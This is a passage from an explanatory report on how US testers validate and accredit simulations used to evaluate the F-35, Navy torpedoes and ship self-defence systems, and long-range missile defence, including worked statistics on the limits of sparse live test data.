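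Government software simulated most of the enemy forces. One program represented a connected air-defence network, with early-warning radars, radars that pick out targets for the missile batteries, and a chain of command. Others supplied fighters and detailed models of 17 surface-to-air missile systems. The models of enemy radars, missiles and fire control came from the US intelligence centres that study foreign aircraft and missiles. Subject-matter experts wrote the default behaviour of the simulated forces, and operators could change it without editing the code.

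A shared battlespace linked all these parts. When a pilot turned towards a missile site, the aircraft's new position changed what the site's radar could detect. The network might then pass the track to a battery. If the battery fired, the missile model would calculate the flight while the F-35's sensors picked up the launch. The result of a mission therefore depended on dozens of models exchanging the right information at the right time.

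The simulator ran in real time because crews were in the cockpits, so this programme had far fewer runs than the million for the notional weapon in the previous section. Even if all 22 cruise-missile missions had succeeded, and were independent draws from one mix of missions, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 12.7%, before any allowance for simulator error.

### Six years late

Lockheed Martin began the work with its own simulator. In 2015 the F-35 programme office transferred the job to a government team, which expected to finish in 2017. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter of its annual report for 2021, found that the schedule had since slipped by nearly a year for every year that passed. The team had underestimated the work needed to integrate and accredit such a complex simulation.

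A dispute over who owned the aircraft model caused part of the delay. The model, "F-35 in a Box", was the only part of the simulator outside the government's direct control. In 2017 Lockheed Martin argued that it had developed parts of the model at its own expense and that the military should pay to use them. The programme office replied that the government had already funded all the F-35's software. The two sides settled on a licence for the operational tests. Testers then found major deficiencies in the model, which Aviation Week says took a few years to resolve.

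By 2020 the building, the cockpits and the digital terrain were in place, but the team had not fully integrated and tuned the models of the F-35, its weapons and the threats. Faults in how several models interacted were hard to fix while the pandemic kept the engineers apart. DOT&E expected the scored missions in mid-to-late 2021, but at the end of that year they had no official date. An independent review in 2021 by two university laboratories and the Software Engineering Institute concluded that the project needed more money and more people.

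DOT&E also objected when the programme office put the simulator under its training department. Pilots can learn useful habits from a training simulator even if a missile's simulated range is somewhat wrong. Scored tests need a more accurate simulator, because the same error may decide whether the aircraft survives the mission.

### Comparing the simulator with flight tests

To validate the simulator, engineers compared its output with recordings from real F-35 flights. They checked components first, such as a single sensor, and then the whole system, to confirm that the models interacted correctly. The Georgia Tech Research Institute developed tools for the comparison and applied them to the F-35's component systems and its sensor fusion (GTRI, 2022). Flight data are noisier than simulated data, so analysts have to rule out measurement error before they attribute a difference between the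 two to the simulator.

Validating simulations of whole missions requires more elaborate recordings. American ranges use a system called Open-Air Battle Shaping, which tracks the aircraft, determines the result of each simulated shot as it happens and removes the losers from the fight. It gives testers a record of who detected and shot whom, which they can compare with a mission flown in the simulator. Schmidt called these data essential for validating the simulator.

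In October 2022 the accreditation authority rated 74% of the component packages as likely to pass. By then the team had reduced its list of "must-fix" deficiencies to two. DOT&E still considered the August 2023 target at risk because system-level checks and rehearsals would probably expose new faults.

The counts of deficiencies and validation packages in DOT&E's public annual reports from 2020 to 2023 measure progress through the paperwork. The reports don't give the size of the gap between simulated and recorded results, or the correlation between them, so an outsider can't use the control-variate formula to estimate how many live missions the 64 simulated ones were worth. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a table of errors in predicted detection range would also reveal a good deal about the detection range.

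The accreditation sped up after the testers took a larger part in it. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency, says that in late 2022 the joint F-35 test team recommended a "non-traditional" approach, joined the validation team and managed the simulator programme overall. This brought in people who knew flight testing and needed the simulator to be right. But the team waiting to run the missions was now helping to manage the work that would clear the simulator for them. DOT&E was outside that arrangement, so its separate review mattered more than usual.

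### Accreditation, trials and production

On 1 September 2023 the executive committee for the F-35's operational test accredited the simulator "with limitations". The simulator still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, which DOT&E said affected the F-35 model, the battlespace, and other threat and friendly models. DOT&E assessed the programme's workarounds, judged that the testing would be adequate and approved the simulated part of the plan.

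The count of 65 deficiencies doesn't show how serious they were, because a wrong cloud texture and a wrong missile seeker would each count as one. DOT&E's annual report names the affected parts but doesn't describe the individual faults. The programme planned to correct them before or during later tests, so they remained in the simulator for the missions that counted towards the evaluation.

Crews completed the 64 missions, which the programme called "runs for score", on 21 September (Military Times, 2023). After a delay of about six years, they finished within three weeks of the accreditation. The crews had rehearsed, but this schedule left little time to investigate a surprising result and repeat the mission.

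DOT&E issued its combined test report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. Schmidt testified that the testing was adequate to evaluate the F-35 "in the operational scenarios and conditions directed" by the test plans, which is a narrower claim than that the simulator predicted combat accurately. POGO, a watchdog group that obtained the redacted report under freedom-of-information law, criticised the speed of the decision, given the deficiencies still visible in the report.

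More than 900 F-35s had already been built when the simulated missions ended (Breaking Defense, 2023), so the production decision came too late to control much. Section 4171, the law that keeps a major programme in low-rate production until it completes operational testing, had delayed formal approval for full-rate production but had not stopped the aircraft from being built. A late simulator is therefore a problem for safety as well as for the schedule, because the armed forces may field hundreds of weapons before they have evidence of how those weapons perform on their hardest missions.

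### The enemy that nobody could fly against

Supporters of the simulator argue that without it, testers would have had no evidence on those missions. In its annual report for 2020, DOT&E called the simulator the only place, "other than actual combat against near-peer adversaries", where testers could adequately evaluate the F-35. Brigadier General Trey Rawls, who commanded AFOTEC, described it as the only secure and realistic setting for such complex tests. Crews from several F-35 fleet units took part in the scored missions and faced a denser array of advanced threats than any other training site could offer. The supporters' argument is strong because most of the offensive range missions went ahead with incomplete or mixed formations.

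Yet the same DOT&E report warned that without open-air data to validate it, the simulator might misrepresent the F-35 and "could provide misleading results" to commanders and Congress. Both statements are reasonable, because no range can supply matching live data for the missions that justified building the simulator.

Flight tests can check much of how the simulation models the F-35. For example, flight recordings will show if the simulated radar detects an emulator at the wrong distance. Flight tests can also check small engagements, with a few aircraft and a few emulators. The simulated missions extend those results to larger numbers and newer weapons, which assumes that the models still interact correctly when many more of them are running. The testers had reason to be cautious about this assumption, because in 2020 they had found persistent faults in how the models interacted.

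The enemy's side is harder to check. An emulator transmits like a foreign radar, but it doesn't launch missiles or operate under a foreign chain of command. Its designers presumably relied on much the same intelligence as the people who modelled the simulated radars. If that intelligence is wrong about how quickly a battery can switch frequencies, for example, the range and the simulator may produce the same wrong result. Only a captured system, a defector's account or a war would expose the error.

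The direction of such an error is not obvious either. The F-35 will look too vulnerable if analysts overestimate a missile, and too safe if they miss a new tactic. A loss in the simulator is therefore probably more useful than a win, because testers can trace it through the recordings, find the sensor or decision responsible, and often check that part in flight. Trusting a win requires assuming that every threat model was at least as dangerous as the real threat.

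DOT&E's recommendations after the test fit this reading. It asked the programme office and the services to budget for better threat models in the simulator and better threat surrogates on the ranges.

### Newer software and other aircraft

The accreditation covered an old version of the F-35. To complete the original test plan, the simulator had to represent software that crews had flown on the ranges in 2018 and 2019. By June 2022, more than a year before the simulated missions, a US test team had finished testing two later releases, all in the open air, because the simulator had not been configured or accredited for them. In February 2024 it had still not been configured or accredited for any upgrade since the original development programme.

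To update the simulator, Lockheed Martin has to deliver a new aircraft model, which licensing problems were again delaying in 2023. The simulator team has to add new weapons and threats, correct the 65 old deficiencies, and compare the result with flights of the new version. DOT&E noted in 2020 that planners were making little effort to collect flight data for that comparison. Three years later, the programme had still not contracted for all the recording instruments that its test aircraft needed. A team updating a simulator for an autonomous weapon that receives new recognition software every few months would have to do the same work at a much faster pace.

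The military is extending the simulator to other aircraft, including the F-22 and F/A-18. The Air Force has added sites at Edwards and Nellis air bases and plans a centre in Alaska, due to open in 2027, where crews in simulators would join missions with aircraft in flight. American rules require separate accreditation for each new aircraft and each new use, although much of the battlespace and many of the threat models will be the same. Any correction or undetected error in a shared threat model will therefore carry over to the tests of every aircraft in the simulator.

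## Navy torpedoes and ship self-defence missiles

An F-35 pilot decides what to attack, but a homing torpedo or a warship's missile defences may have to select targets on their own. The crew of an American submarine gives the Mk 48, the Navy's heavyweight torpedo, an estimate of the target's position and can send updates after launch. The torpedo then uses its sonar to detect, classify and close on a target. On a surface ship, the combat system (the computers that connect the radars to the weapons) can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because the crew may have less than a minute to respond.

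The Navy has used accredited simulations of such weapons since at least 2004. It fires hundreds of torpedoes at sea and owns an uncrewed ship that it can use as a target, so it has more live data to check its simulations against than most programmes do.

### A torpedo in a simulated ocean

The Weapons Analysis Facility in Newport, Rhode Island, now the Environment Centric Weapons Analysis Facility, is a hardware-in-the-loop simulator, in which real weapon components receive simulated signals. Engineers connect a torpedo's guidance electronics to a computer. When the torpedo's software sends a sonar pulse, the computer calculates the echoes from the target, the seabed and the surface, and feeds them to the electronics. When the software signals a turn, the computer moves the simulated torpedo and recalculates the sound. This cycle repeats until the run ends.

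As in the F-35 simulator, the weapon's real software runs in real time. The Navy completed 216 runs in fiscal 2021, and a million ten-minute engagements would take one set of equipment 19 years, running nonstop.

The facility's results are most convincing when it compares two versions of a torpedo, because an error in the simulated ocean affects both. In 2004 the Navy planned to compare a new guidance section with the old one there, and DOT&E supported the plan, with a few shots at sea to confirm the results. The new section completed the simulated comparison, but during the sea trials an electrical fault shorted the module that held the torpedo's program, which DOT&E called a critical design flaw. The simulation tests how the electronics process sound, but not whether they survive a launch and a run through real water.

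The comparison is also less reliable when the new version depends on something the simulation gets wrong. For example, if an update changes how the torpedo filters out seabed echoes, errors in the simulated echoes will no longer affect both versions equally.

### Shots at sea

Each shot at sea occupies a submarine, a target, a range and the people who recover the torpedo. An official at another Navy test site told Seapower (2025) that during the Cold War the Navy ran every torpedo on its ranges before deploying it, which took considerable money and time. Rules that protect marine mammals can also restrict trials, according to *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

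The Navy gets many of its torpedo firings from fleet training. DOT&E's *MK 48 Torpedo Modifications*, a chapter of its annual report for 2020, reported 115 firings of a new software version, APB 5, in under a year. Crews made 102 during training and the other 13 in a dedicated test off Hawaii. In training, real crews use real submarines as targets, but testers have less control over where the shots take place and what the target does.

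| Software version | Live evidence | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APB 5 | 193 firings, against 127 planned | Some countermeasures; submarines in acoustically difficult waters |
| APB 5+ | 8 anti-submarine and 12 anti-ship scenarios | Nothing that prevented a verdict |
| Shallow-water urgent build | 18 firings in July and August 2023 | Performance over a whole mission |

The Navy therefore fired 66 more APB 5 torpedoes than it had planned and still had too few shots under certain conditions. DOT&E blamed a shortage of submarines in the right waters and the priority given to fleet events and free-play exercises. In its report the next year, DOT&E warned that the missing shots would also leave less live data for validating the simulator.

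The Navy used the simulator to check that APB 5+, an update that mainly simplified the torpedo's controls, had not made the torpedo worse against submarines. DOT&E found that the shallow-water update's new feature worked, but the threats in the trials were not representative enough to show how the torpedo would perform over a complete mission. The Navy fielded this update in March 2024.

### The echoes that are hardest to simulate

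A sonar pulse echoes off the seabed, waves and bubbles as well as the target. These background echoes, called reverberation, can drown out the target's echo in shallow water. To simulate them, engineers need to know what the seabed is made of, how rough the surface is, and how temperature bends sound at different depths. Surface ships add to the difficulty because their echoes mix with those from the waves and they leave a wake of bubbles.

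In 2020 DOT&E asked the Navy to finish the simulator's surface-ship models as soon as feasible. In its report for 2024, DOT&E was still asking for those models, along with the reverberation models and live data from the waters the Navy had skipped in the APB 5 trials. The simulator has the least live data from these waters, where its acoustic models probably need it most because conditions are difficult for sonar.

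In all five annual reports from 2020 to 2024, DOT&E said that full accreditation could cut sea firings for the next major version, APB 6, by about half. If APB 6 would otherwise need the 127 firings planned for APB 5, that would mean about 64 fewer. By 2024 DOT&E was applying the estimate to APB 6 on new hardware, which the Navy expects to test in fiscal 2028. Navy officials told GAO that one model had already cut live tests by at least half, after decades of steady funding and data collection, but the public version of GAO's report omits the model's name.

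### Matching simulated runs to real ones

The Navy validates the simulator by comparing how exercise torpedoes perform in the water and in simulation. In its *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation* (2016), DOT&E complained that some services had accredited models after looking at plots of live and simulated data and judging them "close enough". It asked for formal statistical tests wherever possible.

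A standard method for sparse data, Fisher's combined test, works with a single live shot in each condition. For each shot, analysts run the simulator many times under the same conditions and find the share of runs with a result at least as bad as the live one. Call that share *p*. For *N* shots they calculate

*X* = −2 × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

If the simulator is accurate, *X* follows a chi-square distribution with 2*N* degrees of freedom. For example, if six torpedoes, fired in different waters, each miss by a wider margin than 85% of the matching simulated runs, each *p* is 0.15, which is unremarkable for one shot. Together the six shots give *X* = 22.8, and an accurate simulator would produce a value that high only about 3% of the time.

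Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose the simulator predicts hits in 80% of shots when the true figure is 60%. With ten live shots, a test at the 5% significance level would detect the error only 37% of the time. A test using all 193 firings would almost certainly detect it, but only if the error were the same in all conditions. There would be an average of fewer than ten firings for each of twenty combinations of waters, target and countermeasure.

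As with the F-35, DOT&E's public reports on the torpedo from 2020 to 2024 don't give the size of the gap between live and simulated results.

### Defeating a whole raid

Ships can't accumulate live data nearly this fast. Their requirement is also stricter, because one missile that gets through may cripple the ship. The Navy expresses this requirement as the Probability of Raid Annihilation, the chance that a ship defeats every missile in an attack.

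Trials against single missiles don't determine the probability that a ship will defeat every missile in a group. Suppose a ship defeats any one missile 95% of the time, and its chance against each stays the same when four arrive together. If the outcomes are independent, it defeats all four 81% of the time. If every failure comes from a radar fault that lets all four through, the figure is 95%. If failures never coincide, it is 80%. The ship may also do worse against each missile when it has to track and engage several.

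Testers would have to stage 29 live raids without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a ship defeats at least 90% of raids. At four missiles per raid, they would need 116 targets. The Navy instead uses the Probability of Raid Annihilation test bed, known in DOT&E's reports as the Air Warfare/Ship Self-Defense Enterprise test bed. It links simulations of the incoming missiles, the ship's sensors, its combat system and its defensive weapons.

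In 2005 the Navy and DOT&E agreed on how to accredit the test bed. Testers fire live missiles from crewed ships at longer ranges and from an uncrewed ship at close range, then repeat the events in the test bed and compare the results. The Navy has applied this method to amphibious ships, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Zumwalt-class destroyer and the Ford-class aircraft carrier.

### The last few miles

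Safety rules keep targets away from crewed ships, because a target or the debris from an intercept could hit the crew. In 2013, according to DOT&E, subsonic targets had to stay about 2 nautical miles away and supersonic ones about 5. Supersonic targets also had to fly on a path offset by about a mile, so none came straight at the ship. The Navy tightened the rules after a target drone accidentally hit the cruiser USS *Chancellorsville* that November.

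The excluded zone takes up a large part of the engagement. The curve of the Earth hides a missile flying at 4 metres from a radar 16 metres above the water until the missile is about 25 km away. At 700 metres per second, the missile arrives 35 seconds later, and it spends the last 13 of those seconds inside the 5-mile limit. Any second attempt at an intercept would take place in those 13 seconds. The offset also exposes more of the target's side to the radar and makes the target cross in front of the defending missile.

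The Self Defense Test Ship, the former destroyer *Paul F. Foster*, supplies the missing data. The Navy has operated it by remote control as a test ship since 2006. Because nobody is on board during the dangerous part of a trial, targets can fly realistic attacks at close range. The Navy used it extensively from 2018 to 2020 for the Ford and Zumwalt classes.

### The dispute over Flight III

The test ship lacked the equipment of the Navy's next major destroyer, the DDG 51 Flight III, which combines a new radar with an upgraded version of the Aegis combat system. Breaking Defense explained that testing the components separately wouldn't be enough, because the hard part was getting them to work together. DOT&E wanted an uncrewed ship with both the radar and Aegis, and in 2013 it rejected two of the Navy's test plans because neither included such a ship.

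The Navy's plans would have avoided that expense by relying on crewed ships and simulation. The Navy considered MEDUSA, its simulation of Aegis, high-fidelity. There is a reasonable case for this approach. Crewed ships can test detection, tracking, launch and the early part of an engagement, and the existing test ship had already produced close-in results for the ESSM, the short-range missile that Flight III would use. A special test ship also takes money that could buy weapons.

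DOT&E replied that the results for the ESSM against supersonic targets came from ships with a different guidance mode or different radars. Its report for 2016 also objected that safety rules would prevent crewed ships from running five of the seven self-defence scenarios in the Navy's own requirements for the Aegis upgrade. DOT&E expected the other two to be much less realistic.

It also criticised MEDUSA, which simulated the software's specification rather than the code that runs on the ship. Live firings and tracking exercises in 2011 had exposed five errors in the Aegis code. Three contributed to a failed engagement with one type of missile, another to a failed ESSM engagement, and the last to several failed simulated engagements during tracking exercises. A simulation of the specification leaves out such errors, so it overestimates what the ship can do.

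That is strong evidence against MEDUSA, but weaker evidence for a new test ship. The 2011 trials revealed the errors without one, and the Navy could have run the actual code in its simulation, as it had for the amphibious ship *San Antonio*. The case for the test ship depends mainly on the close-in scenarios, where better software in the simulator can't make up for missing measurements.

DOT&E put the cost of building and operating the test ship at about $350 million, compared with at least $55 billion for 22 or more destroyers. Defense Daily quoted other DOT&E figures of $45 billion for 22 destroyers and $14 billion for their radar. Either way, the test ship would cost less than 1% of the price of the fleet. That alone doesn't show that the trials would be worth the money. But at $2.5 billion a destroyer, the test ship would pay for itself if it had a one-in-seven chance of preventing the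 loss of one, even without counting the lives of the crew. To prevent a loss, the trials would have to find a serious flaw that other tests had missed, and the Navy would have to fix it.

The Pentagon's leaders sided with DOT&E. After the Pentagon's cost-assessment office studied four options for trials at sea, the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the Navy in February 2016 to start buying equipment for the test ship, and in November to fund the work fully. The Navy complied at first but then removed all the money, according to *DDG 51 Flight III Destroyer/Air and Missile Defense Radar (AMDR)/Aegis Combat System*, a chapter of DOT&E's 2017 report. In May 2017 the Deputy Secretary ordered the Navy to restore the money, but the Navy had not done so by the time of that report.

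The outcome is unclear from the public record. The first Flight III destroyer, USS *Jack H. Lucas*, has taken part in operational testing, which the Navy expects to finish in fiscal 2028, according to DOT&E. GAO reports that the old test ship will conduct more self-defence trials this decade, but the public version of its report omits which ship classes will benefit.

The old ship may not last that long. It has not been in dry dock since 2012, and low-pressure water blew a hole in one of its tanks during cleaning. The Navy has no plan to replace it. Acquisition officials told GAO that they had no requirement for a test ship after fiscal 2029, partly because newer programmes are not yet far enough along to set one. The testers expect to need a test ship well into the next decade, because crewed ships will still be off limits and simulations will still need live close-range data.

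### Targets that stand in for missiles

Even an ideal test ship would face surrogates instead of an adversary's missiles. A surrogate can match a missile's speed and height but differ in other ways that affect the test. If its radar echo is four times as strong as the missile's, a radar can detect it about 40% farther away, unless the horizon limits the detection range for both. Testers can't use a surrogate that lacks the missile's homing radar to learn whether a decoy would have fooled the missile. A lightly built drone may also break up after damage that would leave a sturdier missile flying.

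Simulation can correct for some of the differences between the surrogate and the real missile. Testers first model the surrogate in the test bed and check that the simulation reproduces the live trial. They then replace the surrogate model with a model of the real missile. The live trial validates the ship's side of the engagement and the surrogate model, but the model of the real missile still depends on intelligence about that missile. If the real missile weaves in its final seconds and the surrogate flew straight, the trial also does not test the ship's response to weaving.

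Some trials lack even a surrogate. GAO found a test plan that listed a missing target as a limitation because the Navy had never developed it. The torpedo programme has a similar problem with countermeasures, the devices that a submarine releases to confuse a torpedo. The Navy is developing better surrogates for both mobile and stationary countermeasures, but doesn't expect to use them in operational tests until fiscal 2028.

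### Choosing the close-in shots

A few close-in shots can still validate a lot, because each produces a detailed timeline. Testers can check the simulation against when the radar first detected the target, when the combat system decided to fire, and how far away the intercept took place. If the simulation leaves out a delay that occurs in every close-in engagement, one good shot may reveal it. Ten shots have a 94% chance of showing a problem at least once if it affects a quarter of engagements, but only an 18% chance if it affects one in fifty.

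Testers can improve these odds by choosing shots where the simulation predicts that the ship will narrowly escape, since a small error there changes the result. They may also pick the fastest, lowest-flying target available, assuming that a ship that defeats it will defeat easier ones. That assumption is sound for the flight of a missile, where more time generally helps the defender, but less safe for software, which may classify a slower target differently and handle it with code that the harder test never ran.

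DOT&E's 2016 guidance called it "extremely dangerous" to extend a simulation into conditions where the physical effects, timelines or threats differ significantly from those in the validation trials. Close-in shots partly address this problem for a ship by showing the radar, software and missiles working together in the final seconds, but they don't provide a precise estimate of the Probability of Raid Annihilation. Ten live raids without a failure would still be consistent with a ship that loses one raid in four, and pairing each with a simulated raid would not tighten that bound, for the reason given in the worked example. Any official figure of 90% or more would have to come mostly from the test bed, including its untested models of the enemy's missiles.

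## Long-range missile defence

The American defence against intercontinental missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), tries to stop a missile in space, in the middle of a flight of thousands of kilometres, whereas a warship's missiles stop an attack in its last few miles. Satellites detect the launch, radars track the missile, and command software calculates where an interceptor could meet it. Officers decide whether to fire. The interceptor then releases a kill vehicle, a small craft with an infrared sensor, which must pick out the warhead from any decoys and debris without human input and destroy it by colliding with it.

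The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system for the Pentagon, has flown about twenty intercept tests since 1999, none of which resembled a full attack. The Pentagon therefore judges the defence largely from ground tests, in which linked models simulate an engagement.

### About twenty intercept tests

The number of successful intercept tests is disputed. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018) listed 10 successes in 18 attempts. By December 2021 the agency listed 12 in 19, adding two successes but only one attempt. This is probably because of a test in fiscal 2019 in which, according to GAO, the agency launched two interceptors at one target. Another test succeeded in December 2023, which makes the record 12 out of 20 if the double launch counts as one success.

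The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* would also remove the FTG-02 test from the count of successful intercepts, because the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow without destroying it. Michael Gilmore, a former head of DOT&E, scored that test "a hit, but not a kill".

Eight failures in twenty tests put the upper bound on the failure rate at 61%. That calculation assumes the tests were drawn from one mix of engagements with one interceptor design, but they weren't. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016), the ten tests from 1999 to 2005 used prototype and surrogate components, and every interceptor was launched from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021) lists interceptor launch times between 2:22 and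 4:39 in the afternoon for the first seven tests. Sunlight changes how bright an object looks to an infrared sensor, so those tests are weak evidence of how the interceptor would perform against an attack at night.

The targets were also easier to intercept than the missiles the system is meant to stop. The agency first intercepted a target of intercontinental range in fiscal 2017, 18 years after the first test. The War Zone's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked* reported that the target in December 2023 was an intermediate-range missile, though it carried countermeasures.

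More tests would help, but each one uses up an interceptor and a large target missile, and occupies radars, ships and a stretch of ocean. DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan in December 2024 because it lacked the resources for future flight tests. Two ships that support the tests are also near the end of their service lives, and their replacement is not funded.

Official assessments of this record differ. In early 2016, *Missile Shield Still Has Much to Prove*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that DOT&E called the interceptors capable of defending the country from a limited North Korean or Iranian attack, while GAO found the flight tests "insufficient to demonstrate that an operationally useful defense capability exists". More recently, DOT&E wrote that GMD "has demonstrated the capability" to stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. A few successes are enough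 to demonstrate a capability in that sense, but a commander also needs to know how often the system will work.

### Joining the models

A ground test begins with a threat model, which simulates the attacking missile's flight. Shared environmental models supply gravity, the atmosphere and the shape of the Earth. Each radar model calculates what its radar would detect and sends a track through simulated communications to the command software, which combines the tracks and assigns an interceptor. An interceptor model then simulates the interceptor's flight and its search for the warhead. Some of these models are entirely software, and others include real equipment.

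The developers of each part of the defence built their model separately. Dent and Parsons, who worked with the operational test agency for missile defence, explain in *System-Level Accreditation Challenges for the Ballistic Missile Defense System* that joining the models creates possibly hundreds of logic paths that nobody exercises when checking one model alone. They add that a small deviation in one part can grow as the engagement proceeds.

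Errors that look tolerable in each model can compound when the models are joined. Suppose an engagement has five steps, and the real system completes each one 90% of the time, but the model of each step predicts 95%. A test agency might well accept an error of five percentage points in a single model. But if the steps succeed independently, the joined simulation predicts success in 77% of engagements, while the real system succeeds in 59%.

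Models in the same test can also simulate different attacks. Test officials told GAO that in one ground test, the model of one part of the system rejected the intended threat model and ran an internal one instead. Its results therefore described a different attack from the one simulated in the rest of the test. The test equipment couldn't confirm that all the models were responding to the same threat, so the same problem could have gone unnoticed in other tests. Accrediting each model separately would not have exposed it.

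For many scenarios there is also no live event to compare with the joined simulation, which Dent and Parsons call the most challenging obstacle. They propose accrediting the simulation for narrower uses. Testers list every objective of the assessment against every model it depends on, check the evidence for each combination, and narrow the intended use until the evidence supports it. In their example, the original use was to assess the defence of the United States against strategic threats from "country A". The narrower use covers only one type of missile from that country, and only "from initial sensor detection up to, but not including, interceptor acquisition".

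That statement is honest, but it covers only the part of an intercept before the kill vehicle starts looking for the warhead. The limit reflects where the live data come from. The Missile Defense Agency can check its radars and communications whenever the Air Force test-launches a missile. In June 2025 it also had a new radar in Alaska track a target representing an intercontinental missile while GMD simulated the intercept. Only an interceptor in flight can supply comparable data on the kill vehicle.

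Rewriting the intended use to fit the evidence reverses the usual order, in which the intended use determines what evidence is needed. This is still legitimate if commanders read the new wording, but many never received it.

### Models used before accreditation

Since 2002 the Missile Defense Agency has had special authority to field equipment outside the normal acquisition rules, but its own policy requires accredited models for operational assessments. In May 2018 GAO reported that the agency had assessed its deliveries from 2015 to 2017 mostly with models that the test agency had not accredited. Defense News' *Is the Missile Defense Agency shooting blind on contracts?* gave GAO's figures.

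| Package of improvements | Share of models accredited |
| --- | --- |
| Enhanced Homeland Defense | 30% |
| European missile defence, phase 2 | 23% |
| Discrimination Improvements for Homeland Defense | 14% |

GAO counted all the environmental models in each package as one model. The test agency had been unable to accredit eight of the most important environmental models in the first package, so counting each one separately would probably have lowered that package's share of accredited models.

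Some accreditations were missing because of paperwork. The test agency wanted the evidence 60 days before each official ground test, and its officials said the Missile Defense Agency had never delivered all of it on time. Others were missing because the simulations contained errors. In 2016 testers compared simulated radar tracks with real ones and found that some simulated radars outperformed the actual radars, so the simulations exaggerated the ability of Aegis ships to launch at a missile that only a distant radar had detected. The test agency had never managed to accredit a threat model before an operational test.

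The Missile Defense Agency replied that the test agency had recently changed its data requirements, leaving too little time to meet them. The reply had some merit, since in 2015 the test agency had replaced a system that allowed partial accreditation with a simple yes or no, which would have made the shares look worse. But GAO had found similar problems since 2009, and the new rating system doesn't explain why a simulated radar outperformed the real one. GAO also objected that the documents delivered with each package did not list which models lacked accreditation. The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations on these points and asked GAO to close them.

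Accreditation has improved considerably since then. Only a small number of models remained unaccredited by August 2023, according to the test agency, as cited in GAO's record of its recommendations. The Pentagon considers the accreditation recommendation closed, but GAO still lists it as open.

In its annual reports, DOT&E wrote in 2006 that a lack of flight data limited confidence in the models, and in 2008 that ground tests could characterise GMD's behaviour but not evaluate its performance. By 2019, according to DOT&E's *Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)*, the models were adequate for some specific scenarios, but not for estimating the whole system's effectiveness numerically.

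DOT&E's 2024 chapter, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, reports that the test agency had accredited over 90% of the models of sensors and other system elements used in ground tests. Yet DOT&E judged the modelling inadequate for operational assessments, because the newer threat models and the models of debris after an intercept had not been accredited. Debris matters because defenders have to look at the fragments and decide whether the warhead is gone or they should fire again. To validate the debris models, the agency would have to fly intercept tests against targets with realistic payloads.

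That year the agency also withdrew funding from a digital simulation of the whole engagement. DOT&E wrote that nobody could fully assess the system without it. In its report for 2025, DOT&E still listed the debris models as a gap, along with an accredited model of Patriot, a shorter-range system.

### From the test record to an attack

The Pentagon uses the ground tests to decide how many interceptors to buy and how many to fire at each missile. A rough calculation shows how much those decisions depend on conditions that the flight tests left out.

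Suppose each interceptor succeeds 60% of the time, as in the test record, and an enemy launches five missiles. The defenders fire four interceptors at each missile. If the shots are independent, all four miss a given missile with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, and the defence destroys all five 88% of the time.

In the tests, however, the crews knew roughly when the target would fly. If a surprise attack left time for only two interceptors per missile, the chance of destroying all five would fall to 42%.

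Decoys could lower the chance of interception even more. Space has no air to slow a light balloon, so it travels alongside the heavy warhead, and the kill vehicle has to tell them apart by appearance. In the first successful tests, the target released one to three balloons. The table assumes that the 60% covers everything except a new, harder choice between the warhead and its decoys, and shows how the result for four interceptors per missile depends on that choice.

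| Chance of choosing the warhead | Success per interceptor | One missile destroyed | All five destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 60% | 97% | 88% |
| 80% | 48% | 93% | 68% |
| 50% | 30% | 76% | 25% |
| 25% | 15% | 48% | 2% |

The first column determines nearly everything, and the live tests give no estimate of it for decoys the agency has never flown against. A simulation can estimate it, but the estimate depends on how the threat model represents the infrared appearance of the enemy's decoys.

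### Four interceptors with the same fault

The table also assumes that interceptors fail independently. If each has a 50% chance of failing, four interceptors all miss with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But if the 50% comes from a single design fault that affects either every interceptor or none in a given attack, all four miss with probability 50%, and firing more wouldn't lower that probability.

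A shared fault can have this effect even if it causes only some of the failures. Suppose it disables all the interceptors in 20% of attacks, and in the other attacks each interceptor fails independently 37.5% of the time. Each interceptor still fails half the time overall, but all four miss in 22% of attacks. Doubling the number of interceptors to eight only reduces that to 20%.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Lather, Rinse, Repeat* (2013) quoted DOT&E on unresolved deficiencies in one version of the GMD kill vehicle, which every interceptor carrying that version would have shared. A year later DOT&E advised the Missile Defense Agency to consider redesigning the kill vehicle, according to Mostly Missile Defense's *The FY 2013 DOT&E Report and the GMD System* (2014). Firing a mixture of versions at each missile would offer some protection against such shared faults, but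 the interceptors would all still rely on the same radars and command software.

Decoys can cause shared failures even when nothing is broken, because four kill vehicles with the same software may all select the same balloon. In the last row of the table, each interceptor's choice among four objects is no better than a guess. Four interceptors choosing independently destroy one missile 48% of the time. If all four choose the same object, the figure falls to 24%. If the command system could send each to a different object, it would rise to 60%.

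Most of the flight tests can't reveal this dependence, because they involved one interceptor each. The double launch in 2019 provided only one observation. A simulation will show the dependence only if someone has thought of the shared fault and put it into the model. If programmers draw each interceptor's failures from separate random numbers, they are assuming independence, and a million simulated salvos will reproduce the 6%.

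### Golden Dome

In 2025 the Pentagon began planning Golden Dome, a much larger missile defence system for the United States that will include parts of the existing one. The Pentagon intends to add many new sensors and weapons, including interceptors in orbit, so there will be far more connections between parts to check. Mineiro (2025), a former congressional staff director, argued that the Pentagon would have to test the system rigorously to deploy it on schedule.

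The Pentagon has not disclosed Golden Dome's architecture, and no official test plan appears to be public. Officials have so far mostly described tests of the connections between its parts. In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), the programme's deputy head, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the first two large tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons. Live tests of those links could provide data for checking a combined simulation as well as its parts.

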